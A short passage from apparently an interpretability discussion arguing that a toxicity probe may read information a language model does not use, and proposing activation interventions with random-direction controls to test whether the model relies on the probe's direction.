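A probe could pass all these tests while reading information that has no effect on what the model does. Palit and colleagues lowered the toxicity probe's score without changing the next token, but this was partly because they had selected features that were absent from the next token's graph. A single token is also a narrow measure of behaviour, since the model's reply might have changed several words later.

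To test whether the model uses the probe's direction, researchers have to change the activations and observe the model's behaviour. They could weaken that direction while the model answers an insult, and record whether it still objects or tries to calm the user. They could then compare the effect across the four cells. If the change affects replies to explicit insults but not to insults in ordinary words, the model uses that direction mainly for offensive vocabulary. Shifting activations by the same amount in random directions would show whether the effect is specific to the probe's direction.

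The opposite mismatch is possible too. The models that Wang and colleagues questioned directly could use information about harm that the probes did not detect.
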